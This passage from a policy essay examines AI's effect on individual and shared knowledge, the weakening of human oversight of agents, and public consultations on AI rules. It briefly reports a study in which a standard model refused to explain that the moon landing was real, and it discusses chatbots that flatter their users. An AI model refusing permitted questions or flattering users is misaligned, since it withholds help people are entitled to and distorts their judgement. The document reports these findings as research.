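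The trap can also become harder to escape over time. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models people who benefit just from doing what everyone else does, so each has a reason to keep using AI even as the collective results get worse. For example, if a teacher set longer assignments because the rest of the class had a chatbot, the one student without one would have more reason to start using one.

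Real students don't all benefit equally from the chatbot. A pupil who has just arrived in the country might get a benefit of 10 and end 3 ahead even when everyone uses it. Enforcement can also do harm, and if searches and false accusations set each student back by 3, a ban would be worse than the trap. The best rule doesn't have to be a ban. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) compares what is best for individuals with what is best for society, assuming that individuals care less than society does about keeping their ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Where AI use weakens that ability, individuals use AI more than is best for society. But some of the effort that AI replaces was redundant, so moderate use can be good for both individuals and society.

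### Could shared knowledge collapse?

In the class example, the cost to others is an assumption. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) derive such a cost from how people learn. In their model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. A community shares general knowledge, such as how a disease works, while context-specific knowledge concerns the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, since a doctor who knows the symptoms but nothing about disease can't treat anyone.

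A person who works through a hard case learns about that case and also adds a little to shared knowledge. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets most of her reward from fixing her own system. If she also explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, the benefit goes mainly to strangers. In the model, each contribution is so small that people ignore it when deciding how hard to work. AI gives advice about the case at hand and, in the model's basic version, adds nothing to shared knowledge. As the advice improves, people put in less effort and so add less to shared knowledge.

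The stock also goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear. Next period's stock is 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λE)), where X is how precise the community's knowledge is now, E is everyone's effort, λ is what a unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. With Σ² at 0.25 and λE at 1, the stock settles at about 1.56. If people permanently halve their effort and don't react to the decline, it settles at about 1.19. In the model, however, people gain less from studying their own case when there is less general knowledge, so they cut their effort again and the stock falls further.

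Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When hardly any general knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain the stock shrinks with the square of the stock, while the effort people choose shrinks with the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge is gradually lost.

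When the elasticity is below 4, better AI still lowers the stock of knowledge, but a community that starts with any knowledge keeps some. Above 4, there are two stable outcomes, one rich in knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the stock a community needs to avoid losing all its knowledge, and past a certain accuracy the rich outcome disappears. In both cases, people's welfare can rise with AI accuracy at first but eventually falls. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore derive a two-stage policy for communities at risk of collapse, which suspends the AI's advice until knowledge has recovered and then permanently caps its accuracy.

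In the model, several conditions can prevent collapse or make it less likely. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT research centre that published the model, notes that learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, where AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it. Collapse is also less likely if communities pool what people learn more effectively, and it may not happen if AI itself improves the pooling fast enough. If AI generates new general knowledge, the stock of shared knowledge never reaches zero, though better AI advice still reduces it. The basic version of the model assumes AI generates no such knowledge, which is already false at least in mathematics, where AI produces new results that software can check.

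Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people like. This is a serious omission because older people teach younger ones, and some people will study a subject whatever the reward, so a real community might keep knowledge that the model's community would lose.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimated the elasticity on which the model's conclusions depend. The best real-world evidence is that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi also say that the model's central mechanism fails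 entirely if people spend the effort they save on harder problems and share the results.

The model therefore shows how harm to others could arise and when it would be ruinous, but not how large it is. That is too little to justify capping AI's accuracy, which would give patients worse advice now to prevent a loss that nobody has measured. The case for pooling knowledge better is stronger because, in the model, better pooling helps whatever the elasticity. However, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that AI systems that pool beliefs can harm learning if they update too quickly, and that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens learning in at least one respect.

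### When skills and AI use change together

The model by Jolakoski and colleagues describes cognitive loss in one person. Its two variables are the ability to reason about new problems and accumulated knowledge. Each supports the other, and AI can strengthen or weaken these connections. In one scenario, AI puts a drag on reasoning but also helps the person turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the drag, both variables decline. If it is between 1 and about 1.9 times as large, knowledge rises while reasoning falls, and above that both improve. For example, with the drag at 0.5 and the help at 0.7, the person gains 3.4 points of knowledge and loses 2.1 points of reasoning on an IQ-like scale.

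Jolakoski and colleagues varied these strengths to explore their effects and did not fit them to data on AI users, so the model can't forecast which outcome will occur. It also can't show that anyone needs a rule, because it contains only one person. Even a steep decline in the model corresponds to the student's own loss of 3, since there is nobody else to bear the loss of 4. In Acemoglu's model, by contrast, the community loses its knowledge even though people choose sensibly.

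Two other models include many people. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people choose between working alone and working with AI. Their skills grow with practice and fade without it, and originality loses value as AI use spreads. Fading skills can lock a population into using AI. Differences in skill weaken this tendency, but they can also split the population into experts and people who depend on AI.

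*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) examines when a population that relies on AI can go back. This is possible only if a person who gives up AI on her own regains enough skill before she is tempted to return to it, which depends on how quickly people relearn, not how quickly they forgot. If this is right, a school worried about lock-in should care a great deal about how easily a sixteen-year-old can relearn essay writing. Average skill is also a poor warning sign, because two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can end in opposite states, depending on how skill is distributed among their members.

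### Paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for a trap of this kind in a study of TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each user would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later make some students a real offer at a randomly drawn price, but only if those students' answers implied that they would accept it. Users wanted $55 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. In an ordinary economic analysis, these amounts would imply that both products make their users better off.

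The researchers then asked how much users would need to be paid to deactivate if the other participants at their university were also being asked to. The averages fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, they asked about shutting the platform down for every participant on the campus. Users were now willing to pay an average of $24 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram.

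A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), explains this mainly by the fear of missing out. Among users who wished a platform away, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave that fear as their main reason for staying. Of people not on TikTok, 83 per cent would pay something for a shutdown, which is the most direct evidence that the platform harms people who do not use it. When asked about a maps app for comparison, only 5 per cent wanted to live in a world without it.

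The result is firmer for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average is small and only 46 per cent of users put a negative value on the platform's existence. The answers are also not entirely consistent, since about 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for a shutdown on campus but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps users find a month off with their friends more appealing than abolition. College students may well be more afraid of missing out than their parents are.

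The experiment did not include chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at a selective American college, where more than 80 per cent had taken up AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Most of them believed that it improved their learning. They may be wrong, but they don't wish the product would vanish, which is an important difference between homework chatbots and the products in the experiment. A school that suspects a trap could borrow Bursztyn's questions and ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up the chatbot for a month, first on their own and then if the whole class gave it up. A student who still wants money in the second case at least doesn't think she is in a trap.

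### Why users can't be the only check

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need to watch what it does and correct it. This weakens the case for leaving oversight to individual users, although that would be simpler. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop to ask for permission. After enough requests, people develop approval fatigue and click yes without much thought. They are also prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree more readily with an answer they see before forming their own. Agents also produce plans and text faster than anyone can read them.

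Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes two opposite ways for a supervisor to fail. Someone with too much to check becomes exhausted, while someone with too little to do stops paying attention, like a radiologist who signs off one correct scan after another. In a survey of 1,488 workers cited in the paper, those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue. This doesn't show that the oversight caused the fatigue, because demanding jobs may involve more of both. The two problems call for nearly opposite remedies, and the same person can have both on the same day.

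Loss of skill makes all this worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A fourteen-year-old using a chatbot is in a harder position still, because she can't spot a bad step in a proof unless she already knows how to do proofs. She may also never see the information she would need to check. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, argues that search engines, feeds and chatbots select and frame information before a person consciously thinks about it. This is more a research proposal than a finding, but people clearly can't review an article that a filter never showed them.

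Mitchell and colleagues complain that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "double-check" the output without giving them the means to do it. That doesn't prove the public must step in. A hospital that pays for its doctors' errors has a reason to limit how many AI reports each doctor checks, and Mitchell and colleagues address their own proposals to developers and employers. But a pupil using a free chatbot at home has no employer to set such limits for her.

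### Why developers leave the problem alone

Developers could in principle remove much of the harm by changing the product, for instance with a tutor that gives hints. They have put little effort into this so far. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on cognitive and mental health among some 18,000 at the leading AI conferences of 2025, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety in general. Two of the ten dealt with addiction. They also searched the technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers published between 2022 and 2025 and found little attention to deskilling and addiction.

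They suggest several reasons, though they admit the list rests heavily on their own perception. The law already punishes some kinds of content, so companies deal with those first. Customers notice false or offensive answers and lose trust in the product. A violent image is also easy to identify, whereas dependence builds up over months of conversations that look harmless individually. Researchers who need to publish prefer problems with ready-made datasets, and universities increasingly follow industry's agenda because industry has the money and computers.

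The commercial reason seems the most important. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for a company to encourage its users to disengage. A company whose chatbot held back answers might lose pupils to a competitor whose chatbot supplied the answers, even if both companies would rather sell something that teaches. Like the students in the class, each company would be afraid to move first, and a common rule would protect whichever of them wanted to do better.

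A count of papers is limited evidence because it covers only published research. A company may study dependence privately or have begun to do so in 2026, but outsiders can't rely on work they can't see.

### The case for leaving people alone

People adapt to new tools, and they may adapt to AI. Kallel and El Louadi describe a long history of similar alarms and cite field studies in which workers with AI finished tasks faster and turned to other activities. AI can also help people learn. For example, hints that ChatGPT wrote in advance helped mathematics learners. Where AI teaches like that, the private cost of 3 is instead a benefit.

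Adaptation is a good reason for patience with adults, who can usually relearn what they need, but a weaker one for children, who won't get the school year back. It also doesn't stop an arms race, because students who have all become very good at using chatbots can still be competing for the same few top marks.

Markets may also help. A school that buys a tutoring program can compare exam results and switch to one that teaches better. In the models with many people, AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as it spreads, which makes independent skill worth more to those who still have it. Businesses can also sell a way out of the trap. Some of the researchers behind the social media experiment founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers to get groups of people to take breaks from social media together. Even they call it an open question whether such schemes will spread.

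Markets work badly when people can't see what they lose by choosing a product. The experiments on flattery found that people preferred the chatbot that flattered them, and there is no reason to expect a fifteen-year-old choosing an app to be more careful. The case for relying on markets is therefore fairly convincing for software that schools buy, but much less convincing for the apps on pupils' phones.

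Some harms are also purely private. An adult who lets a chatbot do all her arithmetic will get worse at arithmetic, and she bears the loss. If she gains 5 from the chatbot and loses 3, she is better off, and even if she loses more than she gains, the choice is hers. The public can inform her, but it shouldn't overrule her. Every lost skill does make a person slightly less useful to others, but if any effect on others were enough to justify collective action, nothing would be left to personal choice. So the size of the harm to others matters, and in the class example a harm of 1 was too small.

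Children and deceived users may need protection even if nobody else suffers. A child can't yet judge whether a product's benefits are worth its harms, and a user misled about a product's effects hasn't really agreed to them. The argument for protecting them is about competence and consent, and calling the harm an externality only confuses it.

A doctor who can no longer find growths without AI is the clearest example of harm to others, because her patients suffer when the system fails. However, the evidence that doctors lose this skill is weak. The evidence that using AI for homework reduces learning is much stronger, but nobody has measured how much one pupil's chatbot use harms the rest of the class. A school can act on a guess about that harm if the action is easy to carry out and undo, such as setting a weekly essay written in class without AI, but a national ban would need a measurement.

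## Asking the public what AI systems should and should not do

Even if a government knew exactly how much one pupil's chatbot use harms the rest of the class, somebody would still have to decide how much lost practice a free evening is worth, and whether a pupil who is new to the language should give up model essays for the sake of her classmates. Rahwan wanted the public to settle such questions. Several companies, some researchers and the state of California have since asked the public, but the answers have had little effect so far.

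Suppose an education ministry wants to consult people about the student chatbot and has to choose who takes part. An open website attracts people who already have opinions, a survey company can match a sample to the census, and a lottery can bring in people who would never volunteer. The ministry also has to decide what to tell participants, for instance whether to show them the exam results from the Turkish high school, and whether they answer alone or argue with one another first. Then it needs a method for combining thousands of answers into something an engineer can use. For the consultation to be more than an opinion poll, somebody must also be obliged to act on the result, or at least to explain in public why not.

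### Six attempts

The largest attempt, which also required the least from each participant, was the Moral Machine, a website built by Rahwan and his colleagues. It shows visitors a driverless car about to crash and has them choose whom it should hit. Rahwan reported more than 30 million decisions by 2017, and the full results appeared a year later in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors mostly chose to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. Young, educated men were overrepresented, and nobody had to act on the visitors' choices. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that a car must not choose between people by age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the clearest in the data.

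In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles drawn from the public. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing between possible responses. In 2023 researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 American adults write an alternative. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities than Anthropic's did.

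The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Raters found the standard model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. These are good results, but they don't show that the public's model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

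When two principles conflicted, the researchers left the trade-off to the model, though this was the part of the work that Rahwan most wanted society to do. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, the exercise led to one added principle, on disability rights. The company published a new constitution in January 2026, which a small internal team wrote with help from the model and some outside experts but without public input, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

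OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes experiments by ten outside teams, to which OpenAI gave $100,000 each. Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single survey may capture a passing mood rather than a lasting value. One team, Collective Dialogues, got Americans to agree on guidelines, even on vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, complains that it led to nothing on a scale that matched OpenAI's reach.

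In a later study of model behaviour, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the ranking model's training on data about human preferences. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, which went through internal review, but nobody checked with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

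According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to let them tailor political content to individuals and put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, although participants had supported both. The process changed the Model Spec only slightly, and OpenAI made the final decisions.

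In Meta's Community Forums, participants discussed a subject with one another in small online groups. The first forum, in 2022, covered harassment in virtual reality. Two later ones covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies may keep data. Landemore regards the forums as proof that large-scale deliberation works, but also as one-off pilots that measured sentiment. She names no product that Meta changed because of them.

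Engaged California is the only one of the six programmes run by a government. It consulted survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires, and then state employees about government efficiency, before it held a consultation on AI. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) shows a questionnaire that was open from May to July 2026, with small-group discussions to follow. The state uses AI to help turn answers into recommendations. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI* reports that, in the consultation of state employees, researchers wrote the categories before AI sorted the ideas, and that they gave up trying to rank them because the data couldn't support a ranking.

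California promises that residents' answers will help shape what the state does next, but this doesn't commit it to any particular action. A bill, the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), would write the programme into law and give the legislature a part in choosing topics. It would also bar outside funders from helping to choose topics or joining the deliberation, and require the state to report each year on what became of the previous year's deliberations. The bill passed the Assembly in May 2026 and went to a Senate committee in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Office of Data and Innovation* (2026).

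| Exercise | Method | Participants | Main result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Online choices between crash victims | Self-selected visitors worldwide | Preferences for people, larger groups and the young | Nothing binding |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Votes on statements, then model training | 1,002 US adults | Less social bias, equal ability | A research model and one added principle |
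| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Grants for ten different experiments | Varied by team | Agreement across parties is possible, but opinions shift | A new team at OpenAI |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | Ranking responses and giving reasons | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 80 per cent agreement with the Model Spec | Small changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta Community Forums, 2022–2024 | Small-group online discussion | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, then more than 1,000 in each later forum | Considered opinions on harassment and chatbots | Landemore names none |
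| Engaged California on AI, 2026 | Open questionnaire, then small groups | Any California resident | Discussions still under way in July 2026 | A promise to use the answers |

### How to combine the answers

The method of counting votes can decide the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two rules for the student chatbot. Group A has 800 people, mostly from families whose children do well at school, and Group B has 200, mostly from families who have recently arrived in the country. The first rule is that the chatbot should never write an essay for a pupil under sixteen, and 90 per cent of A but only 20 per cent of B agree. The second is that it should give two hints and then a model essay if the pupil still wants one, and 65 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B agree. The first rule has more support overall (76 per cent against 64), but only the second has a majority in both groups.

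If every vote counts equally, statement 1 leads with 76 per cent support (720 people in group A and 40 in group B), against 64 per cent for statement 2 (520 and 120). Huang and colleagues instead used group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the shares of each group that agree. Under this rule, statement 2 leads with a score of 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.39, against 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, for statement 1.

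The overall vote is easy to understand and leaves 240 people unhappy instead of 360. It also gives each person the same influence, which multiplication doesn't. Twenty more supporters in group B would raise statement 1's score from 0.18 to 0.27, whereas twenty more in group A would raise it only to 0.185.

The argument for multiplying is that it matters who the unhappy people are. Under statement 1, four-fifths of the immigrant families would have to live with a rule they hadn't agreed to. If that happened on every question, they would have no reason to regard the rules as theirs. Rahwan's social contract depends on the consent of the people an algorithm affects, and support within each group is better evidence of that consent than a large total.

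But multiplying support across groups makes the scores depend on how the groups are drawn. Polis clusters people by their votes, and it found two groups in the Anthropic exercise. If it had divided our group A into four clusters that all voted the same way, statement 1 would score about 0.13 and statement 2 about 0.11, so the winner would change even though nobody's vote had changed. A small group that mostly opposes a statement can also come close to vetoing it, because a statement that only 5 per cent of one group supports can never score above 0.05.

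The Anthropic process required much more agreement than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on AI and law, describes it as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at a score of 0.723 to get 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. A statement with equal support in two groups would need about 85 per cent of each to pass. Neither of our chatbot rules would have come close. The method is therefore good at finding principles that hardly anyone objects to, such as that an AI should be respectful, but it discards the disputed questions on which society most needs a bargain.

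Neither rule records how strongly people feel. The Collective Dialogues team found a few people in every session who thought it wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and who lost every majority vote. Another team, Inclusive.AI, let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show what mattered most to them. Summaries lose information too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote, both in full and in a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the answer to include Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their participant pool.

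A rule that binds every pupil should probably require support in each group, and the ministry should define the groups before voting starts. A plain majority is enough for a default setting that any family can change.

### Dependence, companions and learning

None of the six exercises was mainly about dependence, AI companions or learning. Hitzig and colleagues list the twelve principles from which OpenAI drew its prompts. They cover fairness, empathy and the avoidance of erotica, but not whether a user comes to rely on the model or learns from it. OpenAI concedes that people judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Their support for it is therefore hard to interpret, since they might have answered differently if asked about those risks too.

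The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes the closest exercise, Global Dialogues, which involved more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries in six deliberations in 2025. The project found that 13.7 per cent of participants knew someone who had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI, and 47 per cent said that chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. The project also has communities write tests for AI models.

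Even a low rate of harm could produce the first figure. If every participant knew a hundred people well enough to hear about such an experience, a rate of about one person in 700 would be enough, though that would still be a great many people among a billion users. These answers describe what has happened, but a ministry would also need to know what people want done about it. It could ask parents how many weeks of slower homework they would accept for a given gain in unaided writing, or ask teenagers whether a companion chatbot should ever try to stop them from logging off.

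### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore argued in August 2026 that the public needs a say before AI develops much further, and proposed a worldwide process in three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask users what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would then combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. She points out that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week in 2025, so at least the speed is realistic.

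In the next tier, people would discuss the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators. Participants could correct the machine's summary and replace its justifications with their own. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, says that Engaged California is in effect already doing this. The last and slowest tier would be citizens' assemblies, groups of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence and deliberate, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang argued for the slow version in a 2023 Fortune article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore now adds the faster tiers because there may not be time for the slow version.

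She admits that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. This reply is weak because those corrections often took more than a century and the excluded people had to fight for them. Her design is a better answer, since each slower tier can overrule the faster one. But an early draft tends to shape everything that follows, and if the later tiers are never funded, the companies' version will be the only one.

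The result would also not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. A document like that may suit broad principles, such as that an AI should not deceive people about what it is. It would help little in deciding whether a fourteen-year-old gets two hints before an essay. A school district could hold its own assembly on that question without waiting for a world constitution. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* counts more than 150 examples of local AI governance that the district could draw on.

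### Competence, duplication and publicity

Lippmann would have expected little from asking the public. Rahwan quotes him as saying that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Lippmann thought the public should only check the use of power, with help from experts who disagree publicly. Rahwan responded by leaving questions of fact to the experts and questions of value to the public.

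The division is less clear for the chatbot than Rahwan's reply suggests. Whether pupils should get hints first depends on whether hints protect learning, as well as on values, and the experiments have not settled that question. The public may therefore vote for hints that don't work. It would be better to ask people how much inconvenience they would accept for a given amount of learning, and then have researchers find out which design achieves it.

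In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued that AI as such doesn't need the special democratic approval that a government's coercive power needs, and that wider participation would duplicate existing legislatures and agencies. It would also take a lot of time and money, which can be unjust when the burden falls on people with little of either. And a process focused only on the technology can overlook the larger problem around it. He would rather make existing public administration more democratic.

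Much of this holds for the student chatbot. A consultation on hints would address the wrong problem if the real one is that schools give marks for unsupervised homework, which an education ministry already has the authority to change. Himmelreich's first argument is less persuasive when a school makes every pupil use the product, because the pupils can't refuse and the school exercises public power. A consultation also doesn't have to compete with existing institutions, since an assembly that reports to the education ministry would strengthen the administration he wants to improve.

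His objection applies more strongly to consultations that companies run for themselves, which have no such ministry to report to. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext asks whether these can ever be genuine oversight or are a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. The companies choose which questions to ask and are free to ignore the answers. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher that rule ranks in the Model Spec's hierarchy, which means the public has the least influence over the most important rules.

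Still, a refusal doesn't prove that a consultation was for show. OpenAI had a serious reason to reject individually tailored political content: people who judge one message at a time can't see the danger of sending millions. It also published its data, so outsiders can check its interpretation. A purely promotional exercise would have hidden the disagreements. A fair test is whether the company says beforehand what result would make it change course, and whether outsiders can see if it did. The proposed Californian report on past deliberations would apply roughly that test to a government.

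### Who is missing

OpenAI's participants in 2025 had to read English. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American population by age, gender, income and region, but they screened out people who had never read about generative AI or talked about it with family or friends, because such people had given unusable answers in pilots. The screening improved the data, but it removed the people most likely to suffer from AI use without using AI themselves. Some OpenAI-funded teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and more enthusiastic about its behaviour, than others.

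The gap is even more obvious for the student chatbot, because its users are children and these samples were mostly adults. A consultation about it should include pupils who use it and classmates who don't, since some of the harm may fall on those classmates.

A consultation must include the right people and also give them a wide enough range of answers to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of current language models. A consultation that offers four answers written by a model may therefore leave out the one a participant wanted. OpenAI tried to prevent this by generating answers from different points of view and letting people write their own criteria.

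Choosing participants by lot avoids relying on volunteers, who may not represent the public, but very few people get picked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers focus too much on lotteries and short deliberations, and too little on the lasting publics that shape what large numbers of people do. A citizens' assembly on a company's chatbot will probably have disbanded by the time the company updates it the following spring, but a parents' association will still exist.

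### When AI has already shaped the judges

All these remedies assume that people bring their own opinions to the consultation, but years of using AI may have formed some of those opinions. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for recommender systems, the software that suggests videos, products and routes. People's choices become training data for the system, and its new suggestions influence their next choices. If using a chatbot has led people to like quick answers, their approval of those answers is poor evidence that the chatbot is good for them.

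Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested such a loop with 1,401 people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one experiment, people judged whether groups of faces were on the whole happy or sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further towards sad, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased. The effect was larger than when people saw other people's answers, and participants tended to underestimate how much the AI had influenced them.

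In another experiment, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men. Afterwards they were more likely to pick a white man as the probable manager. But an accurate algorithm made people's judgements more accurate, so contact with AI doesn't always corrupt opinion. These experiments were short and tested narrow judgements, such as judging faces, so their results may not apply to decisions like setting school policy. They do show that people can absorb an AI's bias without noticing, so asking them whether AI has influenced them won't reveal the problem.

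Surveying more people does not correct an error they all share. Suppose a chatbot lowers exam marks by 5 points but its users believe, on average, that it raises them by 3. A survey of a hundred users will show a gain of about 3 points, and a survey of a million will show almost exactly 3, because a larger sample cancels out only the errors that differ from person to person. The Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary ChatGPT believed they had learned as much as everyone else, so a vote among them would have approved the tool that lowered their marks.

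Deliberation can address this problem well when it includes independent evidence. A pupil who sees her own exam result beside that of a classmate who practised from the textbook can correct her belief, however she formed it. The evidence has to come from measurements made without the chatbot, and somebody other than its maker should present it. Without such evidence, members of an assembly might only reassure one another, since they would all share the same mistake.

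Evidence is less help with values. Someone who has never written an essay alone may sincerely see no point in doing so, and no exam result can show that she is wrong. An assembly can at least let her meet people who learned to write before chatbots existed. It can also publish the votes of heavy and light chatbot users separately. A large difference would give the ministry a reason not to treat the total as the settled will of the public. It wouldn't prove that AI had changed anyone's values, because people who like quick answers may be more likely to use chatbots.

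In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, Lahlou (2025) argues that AI produces so much information and complexity that citizens and institutions can't keep up, and he worries about people's capacity to judge at all. Overloaded institutions then govern AI badly, which adds to the overload. If he is right, consulting a billion people puts one more demand on their attention, and they may answer as carelessly as they accept cookies. But his paper presents no measurements of its own, and he says researchers still need to develop a way to measure overload.

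Citizens' assemblies are a partial remedy because they need sustained attention from only a few people. A hundred members, given pay and childcare, can study the student chatbot over several weekends. But people outside the assembly remain overloaded and may have no reason to trust its decisions. Lahlou recommends tools such as Polis that sort and summarise opinions, although he warns that they can also be biased or manipulative.

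The consultation may itself run on AI, which makes the process more circular. In Landemore's quickest tier, a company's chatbot would interview people about itself. A flattering chatbot could make them more confident in their first answers. She cites an Economist investigation of 25 AI models, which found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in 88 countries, so the model that writes the summary may also skew it. She suggests having several models debate the draft, but admits that a few companies would still control them. A stronger safeguard would be for people outside those companies to compare a random sample of the original answers with the summary.

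Some of the answers may not come from people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can fake citizen input, and that the case for AI-assisted deliberation fails if nobody can trust the input. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, finds that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such processes well. An assembly that meets in person avoids fake participants, but its members may still get their opinions from a chatbot.

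AI's influence on public opinion is not a reason to leave the public out of decisions about AI. Newspapers, schools and television have always shaped voters' opinions, and the experts and officials who would decide instead use AI too. Unusually, the companies being judged here make the product that does much of the shaping, which is a reason to keep them from choosing the questions, the evidence and the person who writes the summary. For homework, researchers can supply the evidence by running an exam without laptops. For AI companions, the most useful evidence is in long-term records of use, which an assembly could get only if someone had the power to make the companies hand them over.

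## Dividing responsibility among companies, governments, institutions and users

An assembly can get a company's records only if an official has a duty to demand them and someone at the company has a duty to supply them. Žnidarič and colleagues called for "collective responsibility for cognitive well-being" without saying who would have these duties. Collective responsibility can mean at least three things, which lead to very different policies.

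### Shared blame, shared duties and institutions

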